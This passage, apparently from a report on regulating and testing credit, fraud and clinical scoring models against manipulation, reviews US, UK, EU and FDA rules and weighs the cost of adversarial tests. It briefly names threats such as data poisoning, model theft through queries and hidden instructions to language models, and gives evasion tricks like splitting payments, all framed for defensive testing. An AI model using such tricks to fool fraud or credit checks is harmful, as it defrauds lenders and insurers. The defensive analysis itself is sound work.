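The guidance covers boosted trees and ordinary recurrent networks, but not generative or agentic AI. The agencies don't define "generative", so it is somewhat unclear whether the guidance covers transformers that are trained to predict a customer's next payment but used only to produce a default score. The more natural reading is that it does, because the bank uses them to make a numerical estimate. It probably doesn't cover a language model that reads a payment history and writes an assessment.

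When a bank buys a model, the supplier may withhold the code, data or method as trade secrets. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance, but without the parameters, the bank can't run the strongest attacks itself. It could ask the supplier to run them or to give an independent tester access.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew older texts, including the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

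In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it has 16 components and adds no requirements. The article lists several threats from the framework, including poisoning, theft of a model through queries and hidden instructions to a language model, but not evasion of a scoring model. Some of the advice, such as human approval of important decisions and procedures for suspending a system, would also suit scoring models.

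*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Outside the United States, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It sets out five principles, covering model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. A bank could include adversarial tests in validation, but none of the principles is specifically about them. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including controls over the whole life of a system.

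### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes life and health insurers' systems for assessing risk and setting prices, but the entry for these systems does not mention the detection of false claims.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses and change their output. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial examples. These requirements are much more specific than the American guidance, but the article sets neither the number of edits a model should withstand nor a method for measuring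 it.

The article is also unclear about how far it covers customers who change their real behaviour. The bank has authorised the applicant to use his own account, and the two drug-store purchases really took place. The wording on third parties seems meant for intruders. The wording on adversarial examples fits the applicant better, because he chose the purchases to make the model err. A lender would be wise to assume that the article covers both intruders and customers like him, since the loss is the same.

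Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. European lenders therefore have more than a year to decide what counts as an appropriate test of a credit model.

The Act's robustness duty applies to credit models but not to fraud detectors, which are exempt, even though attackers are most active in payment fraud and more determined there than in credit applications. The exemption is meant to avoid burdening systems that protect customers, and banks already have a strong financial reason to stop thieves. The law treats credit models more strictly because they can harm the applicants they refuse.

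### Medical devices and record systems

American law excludes clinical software from the definition of a medical device if it supports a health professional's decision, doesn't analyse images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A model that gives only a patient's heart-failure risk, such as 0.70, has trouble meeting the last condition, because the doctor can't see how hundreds of codes produced the number.

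In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exclusion narrowly and generally treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026 to give developers more freedom, so the 2022 text is no longer a reliable basis for classifying a model. A model that predicts hospital admissions only to help managers plan staffing is much less likely to be a device.

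When makers of connected medical devices apply to market a device, they must by law give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after its release, and a list of its software components. These duties concern cybersecurity in general, but the FDA's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software lists model evasion and data poisoning among the threats that developers should consider.

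Billing is the medical setting with the clearest motive for manipulation, since a hospital might gain by fooling an insurer's model for screening claims. But the medical device statute excludes software for administrative tasks, including claims processing, so such a model can fall entirely outside the FDA's rules.

Under a 2024 federal rule, makers of certified electronic record systems that supply predictive tools must tell users how the tools were developed and tested. They must also analyse risks to eight qualities of each tool, including robustness and security. The rule doesn't specify an attack to test against or an edit budget. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing much of the information requirement, so a hospital should check which version is in force before asking its supplier for this information.

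These rules mostly apply to the company that makes the software, but many of the items in an assurance file depend on the hospital. The hospital decides who can edit records of old visits, what staff do with an alert and how long the system keeps its logs, and the company can't test those things from outside.

### What supervisors and institutions do in practice

Bank supervisors have recently been more concerned with other risks. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), based on Reuters reporting with unnamed sources, describes American regulators asking banks about Chinese technology and how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, and European supervisors pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. It doesn't mention supervisors asking whether anyone has tried to fool a credit or fraud model.

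The FDIC is also reconsidering how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it has asked for comments on subjects including ransomware and the response to AI threats. It also wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe use of technology from controlled experiments. A bank's offline attack on a copy of its own model is a good example of a controlled experiment, and the FDIC could make such tests easier by confirming that examiners will not hold the results against the bank.

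None of these documents gives the share of banks that test scoring models this way. The most direct published evidence of practice is still Cartella and colleagues' trial on a production fraud system, which involved 44 altered frauds. The attacks on diagnosis codes and medical measurements all used stored research data. The lack of reports doesn't show that no institution runs such tests, because institutions have good reason not to publish results that would help attackers.

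### Whether the tests are worth their cost

A reasonable objection is that all this is too much work for a risk that hardly anyone has seen. Vassilev and colleagues describe several successful attacks on commercial security products, but researchers carried these out as demonstrations, and they "did not result in attacks in the wild". The phishing websites in their report did come from criminals, who used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images instead of optimisation. A bank with a limited security budget might prevent more fraud by spending the money on checking identities or warning customers about scams.

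People attack automated checks when there is money to be made. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for American state agencies. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. According to prosecutors, one man wore wigs to get false driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These methods are closer to impersonation than to the attacks in research papers, but victims lost money to them.

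The evidence therefore supports testing simple tricks first. A bank can test a payment detector by splitting a large payment into small ones or waiting until an earlier payment drops out of the daily total. It can test a credit model by adding ordinary purchases before an application. Investigators can suggest such tricks from past cases, and the bank needs no special software to try them.

An automated search doesn't have to be expensive either. The greedy search described earlier scores 10,000 histories per customer, so testing 1,000 refused applicants would take ten million scores. That is a modest amount of computation for boosted trees, but the sample would have to be smaller for a large transformer. Most of the cost is in writing the rules for valid edits and having people interpret the results.

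A bank can also test a model without making it resistant. Raff and colleagues' calculation showed that a resistant model may not be worth its extra errors when attacks are rare. Testing causes no extra errors, and it gives the bank one of the numbers it needs for that calculation. If ten well-chosen purchases hardly ever get a bad loan approved, the bank can leave the model unchanged.

A successful test attack is harder to act on, because the bank still has to estimate how many customers would try it. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release is useful even without proofs, since it can close off enough routes that an attack is no longer worth the effort. They also warn that institutions that rely on models for important decisions may need safeguards besides testing.

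The American agencies' principle that effort should match a model's importance is a reasonable compromise. A lender could reserve the full file for models that approve large loans without human review, and run only the simple tests on the rest. A hospital could start with models whose alerts are the only prompt for staff to act. Even the simple tests would probably be a waste of money for an age-group model used in marketing.
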